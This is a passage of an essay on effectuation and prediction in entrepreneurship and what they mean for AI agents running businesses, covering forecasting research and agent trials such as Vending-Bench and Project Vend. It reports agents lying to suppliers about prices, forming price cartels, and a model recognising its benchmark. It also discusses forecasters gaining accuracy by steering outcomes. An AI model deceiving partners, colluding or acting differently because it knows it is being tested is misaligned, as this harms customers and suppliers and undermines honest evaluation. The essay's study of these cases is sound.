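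But Sarasvathy draws the contrast too sharply. A hypothesis can also be about how to change a market. The imaginary gas seller predicts that households will switch from charcoal if they can pay as they go, and she tests whether she can create demand rather than whether it already exists. Agarwal and colleagues also have her survey potential partners who could help with transport. And when an effectual founder asks for money in advance, she learns something about demand from the answer, whether or not she calls it a test. The remaining disagreement is about what to do when most people say no, and whether the few who say yes should be able to redesign the product.

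### A direct test

A trial could separate these views by assigning founders at random to four courses of equal length, before their first sale:

1. Scientific approach: founders write a theory, set thresholds in advance and decide by the results of their tests.
2. Advance orders: founders ask for real commitments, but to a product they have already designed.
3. Effectuation: founders ask for commitments and let the people who make them change the product.
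4. Ordinary business training.

The comparison between the advance-orders and effectuation groups matters most. Founders in both groups learn from customers who put money down, but only the effectuation founders let those customers shape the product. If the effectuation founders later sell more to buyers who had no part in the design, commitments probably do more than reveal existing demand. If the two groups do equally well, the benefit probably comes from the information and money that an order provides.

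In each group, about half the founders should be entering established markets and the rest trying to create new ones. Sarasvathy's theory implies that effectuation should have its main advantage in the new markets. If the scientific founders do as well there, that would be evidence against her claim that such markets call for a different method.

The researchers should follow every founder for several years and record losses as well as sales. They should also check whether founders use what they learned, since the scientific courses changed people's reasoning only a little. Instructors who believe equally in all four courses may be hard to find, so researchers on both sides should agree on the materials and measures in advance.

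The trial would have to be large. If about a third of founders give up, as in the European trials, it would need roughly 350 founders in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference in that share. Revenue varies so much that detecting a difference of €7,000 would take about 2,200 founders per group. Losses may vary less, especially if many founders limit what they can lose, so losses might be a better main outcome for a trial of manageable size.

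## Would an AI that shapes events still need to predict them?

An AI that shapes events could do without many forecasts of distant events, but it would still have to predict how its surroundings respond to its actions. The cook in the feedback model likewise had to know whether promotion attracted customers or drove them away. Since 1970 researchers have tried to prove that every capable agent needs such knowledge, and a proof from 2025 comes much closer than the first attempt.

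### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator that responds to events in some system so as to keep the outcome steady. The regulator could be an animal's brain or an airport's control tower. They measured success by entropy, which is low when outcomes are consistent:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. If the same outcome occurs every time, the entropy is 0. With two possible outcomes, the entropy is 1 if they are equally likely and about 0.47 if one occurs 90% of the time.

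Conant and Ashby's theorem is that the simplest regulator that keeps the entropy of outcomes as low as possible takes one fixed action for each state of the system. Suppose that on cold days a regulator sometimes lights the stove, which warms the room, and sometimes opens a window, which leaves it chilly. It could lower the entropy by always choosing whichever action leads to the more common outcome. So an optimal regulator never gets different outcomes from the same state. If several actions in a state lead to the same outcome, it can keep one and drop the rest, leaving a table with one action for each state. Conant and Ashby called this kind of regulator a model of the system. They concluded that anyone who builds a successful regulator has to build a model, deliberately or not, and that a successful brain must form models of its environment.

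This proves much less than the title suggests. For someone who carries an umbrella every day and always stays dry, the entropy is 0 and the table has "umbrella" beside both rain and sun. By Conant and Ashby's definition this person is a model of the weather, although nobody could learn anything about the weather by watching them. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection, that a regulator can pass the test by taking the same action in every state. Consistent outcomes also have low entropy whether they are good or bad, so a founder whose ventures all went bankrupt would count as a perfect regulator. And the proof never requires the regulator to predict what the system will do next.

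Conant and Ashby more usefully compare correcting errors with responding to their causes. A cow's brain makes its body produce more heat once its blood has cooled, but usually the skin senses cold air and the body starts to warm up before the blood temperature changes. Conant and Ashby considered correcting errors inferior because some variation always remains. The cook had this problem too, since she could correct last week's gap but not the latest shock. The cow's skin detects the cold early enough for the body to respond without a weather forecast. An AI with fast information about its customers or suppliers could replace some forecasts in the same way.

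### What an agent with many goals must know

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a machine could act intelligently by sensing and responding, without representing the world internally. Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, asked whether this could be enough for an agent that can reach many different goals. They proved that it could not, under these assumptions:

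- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The chance of moving to each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and these chances never change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, has at least two actions to choose from and does not choose at random.
- For every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, for example, it does at least 90% as well as a perfect agent.

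The goals can include alternatives, such as "repair the machine or find an engineer". The proof uses such goals to infer what the agent knows from its choices.

Suppose an AI runs the cook's lunch service, and a promotion in an ordinary week has a 70% chance of raising orders. A tester who doesn't know this figure tells the AI to run the promotion in ten ordinary weeks. With its first action, the AI commits to one of two outcomes, that orders will rise in at most r of those weeks or that they will rise in more than r, and it succeeds if that outcome occurs. If r is 6, the AI should choose "more than 6", which has a 65% chance. If r is 7, it should choose "at most 7", which has a 62% chance. A perfect agent therefore switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r reaches 7, and the tester can infer from this that the promotion works between about 65% and 74% of the time. Using more weeks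 makes the estimate more precise.

The AI could not keep making the right choice unless its way of choosing already contained this information. A less than perfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimated probability is no larger than

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P is the true probability. If P is 0.5, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.07. An agent that does only 10% as well as a perfect one could be wrong by up to 0.22 at the same n, but if it can keep that up on goals of 10,001 steps, the limit falls to 0.02. Reaching distant goals takes accurate knowledge even for an agent that usually fails.

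Rare events are an exception. If an event has a 0.1% chance of following an action, the estimate of an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 could be off by almost half a percentage point, nearly five times the true probability. The agent could assign the event zero probability and still do well on all its goals.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions, but they still recovered fairly accurate models of the environment from the agents. The models' average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

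### Distant events or the next step?

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term "world model" for everything from video generators to simulators, and that such a model need not capture every aspect of the environment. The model in Richens and colleagues' theorem gives only the chance of each next state after each action. In their closed world, an agent could link these steps to calculate the odds of any later state. It would still have only odds, so it might know that flu reduces orders in 2% of weeks without knowing which weeks.

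An agent that checks its results as it goes seldom needs to predict the whole chain. If it predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and the steps are independent, it has a 36% chance of getting 20 in a row right. If it can look at the result after every step and choose again, it can recover from a mistake. The theorem therefore supports the critics who think founders must know the effects of their actions, but it doesn't imply that they need a five-year sales forecast.

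Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent cares only about the next step, nobody can recover any of the probabilities from its choices, even if it chooses perfectly. The agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. A cook who wants more orders next week can choose promotion because it beats doing nothing, whether it works 60% of the time or 95%. This resembles Sarasvathy's view that founders make deals in the present, each of which makes the next step possible. But the cook still has to know that promotion is the better choice.

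Effectual reasoning may also work with a less complete model because its goals are flexible. The theorem is about agents that can reach any goal they are given, while a flexible founder has to reach only one of several and can choose the one she understands best. An AI could likewise manage with large gaps in its knowledge if it set its goals according to what its partners committed to. It would have less freedom to avoid what it doesn't understand if its goal were fixed and distant.

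The agent in the proof also has to choose before it has tried anything, while a founder can run a trial promotion first. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent that can't learn its environment well enough in advance will have to learn as it goes, and that the speed of its interactions limits how fast it can learn. For example, even if an AI can analyse a month's sales in a second, it still has to wait a month for the data.

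Changing a market breaks the assumption that the chances stay the same, so an AI that does this probably has to know more. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Richens and Everitt that an agent able to adapt to many changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which takes more knowledge than reaching new goals in an unchanging environment.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and can't see everything. The result holds only if the agent does more than half as well as a perfect one, because tossing a coin between two alternatives always achieves at least half of the best possible chance and reveals nothing. Cifuentes also showed that simpler goals with only two alternatives each are enough for agents that don't choose at random.

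The extension has conditions that matter for business. The goals refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can reach a goal without ever finding out that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it may not need to know the underlying world at all. The proof also gives the agent unlimited time, and Cifuentes warns that the result might be false if delay is penalised, as it is for a founder whose money will run out in six months.

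### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Publishing a forecast is itself an action that can change events. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Suppose a magazine forecasts how many lunches a new café will sell each week, and readers treat a high forecast as a recommendation:

lunches sold = 20 + 0.5 × forecast

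If the magazine forecasts 20 lunches, the café sells 30. The magazine raises its forecast to 30, and the café sells 35. If the magazine keeps updating its forecast to match the latest sales, both figures approach 40, where the forecast is correct. Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast like this performatively stable, because it is the best forecast for the conditions it creates. Their main results show when repeated updating leads to such a point. The updates lead to one here because each extra lunch in the forecast adds only half a lunch to sales. If each added two, both figures would keep rising and the forecast would always be too low.

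A stable forecast can still do harm. Suppose lenders trust a bank's forecast of whether a firm will fail. If the bank forecasts a 10% chance of failure, they keep lending and the chance is 10%. If it forecasts 90%, they withdraw and the chance becomes 90%. If it forecasts 50%, the chance is 50%. Each forecast matches the odds it creates, but the average squared error is 0.25 for the 50% forecast and only 0.09 for either of the others. A bank scored on this error can therefore improve its score equally by saving the firm or by ruining it.

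The standard measure for this is performative risk, a forecaster's average error after people have responded to its forecasts. A forecaster that minimises it is performatively optimal. In the example, the 10% and 90% forecasts are optimal, while the 50% forecast is only stable. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the outcomes and still look accurate, and asks whether their predictions are worth having, which the bank example gives reason to doubt.

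An AI rewarded for accuracy would have a reason to make events easier to predict. Sarasvathy describes founders who similarly make a market's future more predictable by shaping it, though they need partners who agree. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who observes that the only way to be certain where a person will be tomorrow is to put them there.

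### Learning and steering

How much an AI could gain this way depends on how far it can move people. Moritz Hardt and his co-authors proposed a measure in *Performative Power* (2022). For each action a firm could take, compare what every person does with what they would have done otherwise, and average the differences. The firm's performative power is the largest average it can produce:

performative power = max over actions f of (1/N) Σ E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)]

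N is the number of people, z(u) is what person u does without the action, z_f(u) is what they do with it, and E is the expected value.

Suppose a delivery app has 1,000 customers, of whom 600 order noodles and 400 order curry. The distance is 1 if a customer switches dishes and 0 otherwise. If the app lists curry first, 200 people switch from noodles to curry, and 50 who dislike being pushed switch the other way. So 250 people change their order, and the average distance is 0.25. If the app's only other option is to send reminders, which change 100 orders, its performative power is 0.25, the larger of the two averages.

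The app makes $2 on each noodle dish and $3 on each curry, and has to prepare the meals in advance. The table doesn't include the cost of unsold meals.

| What the app does | Noodles sold | Curries sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares 500 of each, with no forecast | 500 | 400 | $2,200 |
| Forecasts demand and prepares 600 noodles and 400 curries | 600 | 400 | $2,400 |
| Lists curry first and prepares 450 noodles and 550 curries | 450 | 550 | $2,550 |
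| Lists curry first but still prepares 600 noodles and 400 curries | 450 | 400 | $2,100 |

The app gains $200 by learning what people want and another $150 by steering them towards curry. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, treat learning and steering as two separate ways a predictor can do well. But the app earns the extra $150 only if it predicts how customers will respond. If it changes the list and prepares the same meals as before, it makes less than it did with no forecast.

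Performative power therefore measures how much a firm can change what people do, whether or not it can predict the direction of the change. The 50 customers who switched to noodles add to the app's power even though they reduce its profit. A firm can have great power and use it badly, like the player who adds balls to the urn without knowing which colour wins.

*Performative Power* also shows that a firm with little of this power can't do better than learning from the data it observes. In its models, power depends on how much people are willing to change in response. A monopoly can have a lot of power, and has the most if it can treat each user differently. The paper proposes measuring power on real platforms by how much an item's position on screen changes what people do.

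A new venture may have much performative power over only the few customers it can reach. An AI through which millions of people already buy things would start with much more, and could profit from steering them long before a founder could.

### How well AI forecasts now

AI systems now forecast specific near-term events about as well as the best human forecasters. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that no AI had won it before. In an earlier Cup, people took the top two places and an AI came third, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Luck greatly affects the results because each Cup has only about fifty questions, such as who will win an election.

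Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The table gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, as reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of 0 means a tie.

| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
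| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better (p = .935). Still, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. The result also depended on which bots were on the team, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. According to Harford, superforecasters score 68.9 and the best specialised AI forecasters 68.8, while ordinary people score 62.8 and general-purpose language models just over 61. Someone who gave every event a 50% chance would score 50, and someone who was certain and right every time would score 100. A forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to each of a series of events that all happened. The superforecasters answered their questions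 in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones, so the comparison depends on an adjustment for difficulty. The institute's report is titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

Most of these questions ask what will happen, but an AI that shapes events mainly needs to know what will happen if it acts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives much weaker evidence that AI can predict this. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still worse at these than top superforecasters, and wouldn't guess whether it was better than an average smart person.

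Even a good conditional forecast may not reveal the effect of an action. Alexander's example is a party that wins an election because the economy is already bad. The economy may well be bad after the party wins, but that doesn't mean the party harmed it. Readers could misinterpret the surveys of founders in the same way.

An AI could try to separate causes by forecasting many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, too many for a team of people but not for a computer. Researchers at the institute are using *Freeciv*, a strategy game, to find out how well AI predicts causes. They can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on, then compare the results with and without the change, which is impossible with real history. But the game has fixed rules, so it can't show how an AI would cope with a kind of event that nobody had thought of.

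### Outcomes nobody can yet describe

To score a forecast, someone has to write down the question first. In 1997 nobody could have asked a forecaster how many clothing shops would use ten-cent radio tags, because Sarma had not yet proposed one. Success on questions about elections is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can predict under Knightian uncertainty in its strongest sense, where people can't list the possible outcomes.

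In *Are the Futures Computable?*, Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025) ask what AI means for entrepreneurs who face this uncertainty. Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues argue in a published commentary, *Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty*, that the concept itself should be reconsidered. A good reason to do so is that some outcomes are impossible to list only because nobody has thought of them yet, and an AI might think of them sooner. An AI that could have invented the ten-cent tag could also have tried to predict who would buy it. For inventions, then, an AI may become better at predicting events as it becomes better at shaping them.

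The management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg doubt that AI can do this. In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), they argue that AI predicts from past data, while people can form a theory that contradicts the data and then run experiments to produce new evidence. Their main example is the Wright brothers, who worked on powered flight when most of the evidence suggested it would fail. This is a strong objection to relying on a system that only extrapolates, but a weaker one against an AI agent that can propose a theory and test it, as the scientific approach teaches founders to do. AI systems have already produced knowledge that was not in their data. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 leading forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, by the end of that year, and that AI then solved one. However,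 a theory about a market takes much longer to test than a proof takes to check, because the test depends on waiting for customers.

That forecast also shows a limit of AI forecasting, since both AI and human forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. An AI that planned around its own future abilities, or its rivals', would be relying on forecasts in a field where the usual methods have done badly.

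In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would face lasting limits and would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The Metaculus Cup result counts against the first prediction, but the tie between the two teams of ten is still consistent with it. Even if they are right about persuasion, an AI could influence people in other ways. The delivery app changed what a quarter of its customers ate by reordering a list, without persuading anyone that curry was better.

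The same dispute has revived an old argument about central planning. Some scholars and policymakers think AI could supply the information that state planners have always lacked. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* describes a working paper by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on the limits of AI for prediction and planning. A state can influence people's behavior more than any delivery app can, because it can pass laws, but like the app it still has to predict how people will respond, and on a larger scale.

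More capability improves prediction least when the outcome depends on someone equally capable. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random will lose only a third of the games on average, however intelligent the opponent is. Two firms that both use advanced AI to decide when to enter a market may face a similar situation, because each has a reason to avoid being predictable. A more powerful AI could beat today's rivals and still fail to predict rivals that have improved as much as it has. It might do better to sign an agreement with them, as Sarasvathy would recommend, but it would then have to predict whether they would keep it.

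## What have AI agents done when running a business?

AI agents can now run a simulated vending machine at a profit for a year, but most of the real businesses they have run have lost money. An AI agent is a model that can take a long series of actions in software, such as emailing suppliers, setting prices and placing orders. Some of what these agents do looks effectual, such as letting customers change what the agents sell, but people had often built that behaviour into the agent's instructions, its tools or the rules of the test.

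### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI systems, has run most of these trials. It began with a simulation. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether models could run a simulated vending machine business over a long period. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made by the AI company Anthropic, managed the machine well. In its shortest run, it couldn't stock the machine, searched for a support team that did not exist and announced that it was closing the business. When the simulation kept charging fees, it sent an emergency email to complain. Quitting at a loss limit set in advance can be sensible, but this model quit because it was confused.

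In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, stocks the vending machine and sets prices. It also pays a $2 daily fee, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers overcharge or try to substitute different goods, and suppliers can go out of business. Deliveries can also arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

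The table shows several models' average year-end balances, taken from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average final balance | Gain or loss on the $500 start |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | +$15,015 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | +$13,928 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | +$10,682 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | +$10,037 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | +$8,735 |
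| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | +$4,922 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | −$465 |

According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000. The best of these models made about a quarter of that. The top models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers.

### Selling to customers who cannot change

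A newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, came only 12th. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on the result, explains that the model suspected it was taking a test and remembered reading the paper about it. It recalled that each product had a base level of sales, a reference price and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales fall as the price rises. One common way to combine these numbers is:

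sales = base sales × (price / reference price)^(−elasticity)

Suppose a drink costs the agent $1 and has base sales of 10 a day, a reference price of $2 and an elasticity of 2. The most profitable price is $2, which earns a profit of $10 a day. If the agent finds a supplier who charges 80 cents, it should cut its price to $1.60. It will then sell about 15.6 drinks a day and earn a profit of $12.50.

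The agent can therefore earn more by learning these numbers and bargaining well. But it can't persuade an office to order lunch from it every Friday, or develop a new drink with a customer. In Sarasvathy's terms, the market is exogenous, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can shape a market.

Fable 5.2 placed only small orders, which is consistent with the affordable-loss rule, but it may have done so because it distrusted the suppliers. The orders were too small to earn the wholesale discounts it needed. The scoring also gives an agent little reason to follow the rule, because the headline score is an average across runs and rewards a high expected return even if the agent often ruins the business. An agent that went bankrupt in half its runs and made $22,000 in the others would average $11,000 and score higher than one that finished every run with $10,000.

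*AutoVend* (2026) tested five agents on managing stock for a network of vending machines, where every restocking trip cost money. Four of the five did worse than a program that followed fixed inventory rules.

### Bargains, lies and cartels

The simulated suppliers do respond to what an agent says, so the test can show whether the agent negotiates good terms. Some models got good terms by lying. Opus 5.5 told one supplier that it was paying a competitor $1.00 for a soda when it was actually paying $1.35. It had asked for the $1.00 price and been refused, but the new supplier matched it. In another run, it cut the prices it had really paid by about 21% and presented the lower figures as what its previous distributor had charged. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

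The agents were told that only the final bank balance would count, which gave them a reason to lie, but those that lied still chose to. They could have done well without lying, since GPT-6 Astra made the most money and Andon Labs never saw it lie. Sarasvathy and Dew expected opportunists to appear once a market became predictable, and the market for canned drinks is predictable from the first day.

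Andon Labs also runs a competitive version called the Arena, in which several agents manage machines at the same location and may cooperate and trade. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. In one contest, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that another Claude model, Mythos, made a rival so dependent on it for wholesale supplies that it could dictate the rival's prices. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times but rejected it each time.

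These agents changed the market in a limited sense by altering the relationships between sellers. The rules allowed cooperation, but the agents themselves decided to fix prices. An effectual founder also gathers partners so that she has fewer opponents' moves to predict, but the customers who pay a cartel's higher prices have no say in the deal. GPT-5.5 won its round by charging less, so price fixing wasn't the only way to win.

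### A shop in an office

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs opened a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and put a Claude model nicknamed Claudius in charge. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Customers could message the agent to ask for new products.

The people who set up the shop imposed the first limits on its losses. In instructions that Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, they told the agent, Claudius, that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero and that it should not order far more than the machine could hold. The shop lost money anyway. Employees asked for tungsten cubes and talked Claudius into selling them at a substantial loss. Customers had changed what the shop sold, as they might in an effectual venture, but they hadn't committed enough money to cover the cost.

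The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used newer models and went much better. Claudius became reliable at finding goods and pricing them at a profit, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The business also expanded to New York and London.

People had made many of the changes behind this improvement:

- They gave Claudius a way to collect payment before it ordered an item, which turned a customer's request into a commitment.
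- They let it see what it had paid for everything in stock, so that it was less likely to sell at a loss.
- They made it check costs and delivery times before answering a request, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes.
- They kept control of purchases, so that Claudius always had to go through a human to buy anything.

They also added two more agents. One, a chief executive called Seymour Cash, was supposed to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, and refunds tripled. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of Cash. The other agent, Clothius, designed custom clothing and other goods to employees' specifications, and many of these products made a decent profit. Clothius even made money on some tungsten cubes, which was much easier after Andon Labs bought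 a machine to engrave them. This resembles the way a partner's contribution can make a new product possible, although Andon Labs had a stake in the experiment as well as in the cubes.

The agents still failed to limit their losses when a deal was unfamiliar. An engineer asked for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with the shop paying the difference if the market price rose. If the price had risen to $2 a pound, the shop would have owed $540, and its potential loss had no limit. Cash cancelled the plan only after another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

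Friendly customers may have made the shop look safer than it was. Anthropic says its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. Futurism reports that when Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the system, an AI-run kiosk with $1,000 bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and soon went broke. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems arose because the models were trained to be helpful and so treated customers as friends.

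### A café in Stockholm and a store in San Francisco

Andon Labs gave its next agents more freedom. In April 2026 it opened a café in Stockholm. Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, ran the café with a budget of about $21,000, and human baristas made the coffee. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona's instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself.

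Mona was good at getting other people to take part. It arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers for bread and pastries. When the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026). At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, another agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. But Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, so these hires can't show whether an agent could attract the same commitments without an established company behind it.

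Mona handled surprises less well. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the café's fresh sandwiches. It also ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. In Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), Mona suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Eventually the baristas put the strange purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame". Turning a mistake into something for customers to enjoy is a good example of the lemonade principle, but the idea came from the baristas rather than Mona.

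An Andon Labs staff member blamed some of the over-ordering on Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Mona forgot what it had bought after earlier orders dropped out of the window. Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten the lateness policy it had written, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Humans reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal. An agent that forgets its promises will struggle to build a venture on commitments, because partners need to know that an agreement will still hold next month.

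Neither business has done well. By May the café had sold just over $5,700 worth of food and drink and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, although much of the money had gone on one-time set-up costs (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Those costs were a weaker explanation by November, when most days brought fewer than ten purchases. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) sums up a reporter's visit to Andon Market as "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast".

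New cafés and shops often lose money under human managers too, and Andon Labs did not open matching ones run by people. The losses therefore show that these agents had not found a profitable business, but they don't show how much worse the agents did than an ordinary first-time owner would have.

### Businesses that the agents chose themselves

Someone else chose the café for Mona to run and the shop for Claudius. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, each AI model thinks up its own business, sells to real customers and tries to earn more than its rivals. Eight of the businesses listed in early December 2026 had made a total of 11 sales and lost $1,142. One, a same-day printing service for funeral programmes, had made two sales and lost $503. Another, Translated by Tomorrow, had made one sale and lost $104. Three others had lost less than $100 each without selling anything, and a fourth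 had lost only $18.

Losses this small are consistent with following the affordable-loss rule, but a small budget or an early start date could also explain them. Sales figures also don't show whether any agent changed its product for a customer. These businesses are still better than a vending machine for studying effectuation, because the agents can choose what to sell and real buyers can ask for something else.

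In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, describes telling Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The agent screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople about park and water projects before cities invited bids. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. It estimated a 20% to 40% chance of success.

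The model largely reasoned causally. It started with a target, compared options and designed the product, prices and marketing plan before any salesperson had agreed to pay. But Mollick had set the target, and the limit he put on his own time made it harder for the model to use his contacts. He stopped the project at the demonstration stage, so nobody knows whether the model would have changed the newsletter after talking to customers. He thought the plan would have impressed him if a team of MBA students had produced it. The MBA students in Sarasvathy's think-aloud task also mostly reasoned causally.

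### First attempts and other people's corrections

An effectual venture improves as other people respond to it, so an agent has to notice when its first idea is not good enough. Evidence from other open-ended work suggests that current models are weak at this. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

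Epoch's tasks involve research and writing, so they provide little direct evidence about selling coffee. But a founder who favors her own design over a customer's better one will have trouble with the crazy-quilt principle, and a model that does the same may too. Mollick saw something similar when he asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a university course on poetry. The first version was accurate but joyless. Once he complained, the model fixed each problem within minutes, but it hadn't identified any of them itself. That suggests current agents may do better with partners who point out problems than on their own.

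Combining people and AI does not reliably improve a business, though. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues report a five-month randomised trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some owners could ask an AI mentor for advice over WhatsApp, and the others received an ordinary business guide. On average, the AI made no clear difference to revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing well gained about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. The mentor used GPT-4, and a newer model might give better advice. Owners would still have to judge which advice suited their business, and Rapp and colleagues say effectual founders can't avoid that kind of judgment.

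### A market that an agent could change

None of these trials compares an agent that forecasts with one that seeks commitments. They report balances, sales and misconduct, but not whether one customer's commitment changed a product in a way that attracted others. A simulation could measure this if the agents' actions could change what buyers wanted.

Suppose the market has 200 buyers, and the most that one of them would pay for a product changes each week as follows:

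v(t+1) = v(t) + m·a(t)

Here v(t) is the most the buyer would pay in week t, and a(t) is how much the agent's latest action would change that amount if the buyer were fully open to influence. The number m, from 0 to 1, is how open buyers are. If a buyer would pay at most $3 this week and a(t) for a free sample is $2, the buyer will pay at most $3 next week when m is 0, $4 when it is 0.5 and $5 when it is 1. Some actions, such as advertising that annoys people, should have a negative effect. The agents would not know m or which actions backfire.

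Researchers would give copies of the same model equal budgets and assign them at random to three groups:

1. Forecasting: the agent can buy surveys and sales data, and has to write a sales forecast before it chooses or changes a product.
2. Commitment-seeking: the agent has to ask buyers for deposits, and those who pay can change the product.
3. Both: the agent can use surveys, forecasts and deposits in any order.

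Every agent should be able to hand out samples, advertise and change prices. Otherwise the agents that seek commitments might win only because they had more ways to influence buyers. As in the trial proposed for founders, a fourth group could take deposits for a product that buyers cannot change.

The forecasting agents should have their best chance when m is 0, because nothing they do can alter demand. If Sarasvathy is right, the commitment-seeking agents should catch up as m rises and eventually overtake them. If the forecasting agents do just as well when m is 1, an agent can apparently shape a market by predicting how buyers will respond, without giving them a say in the product.

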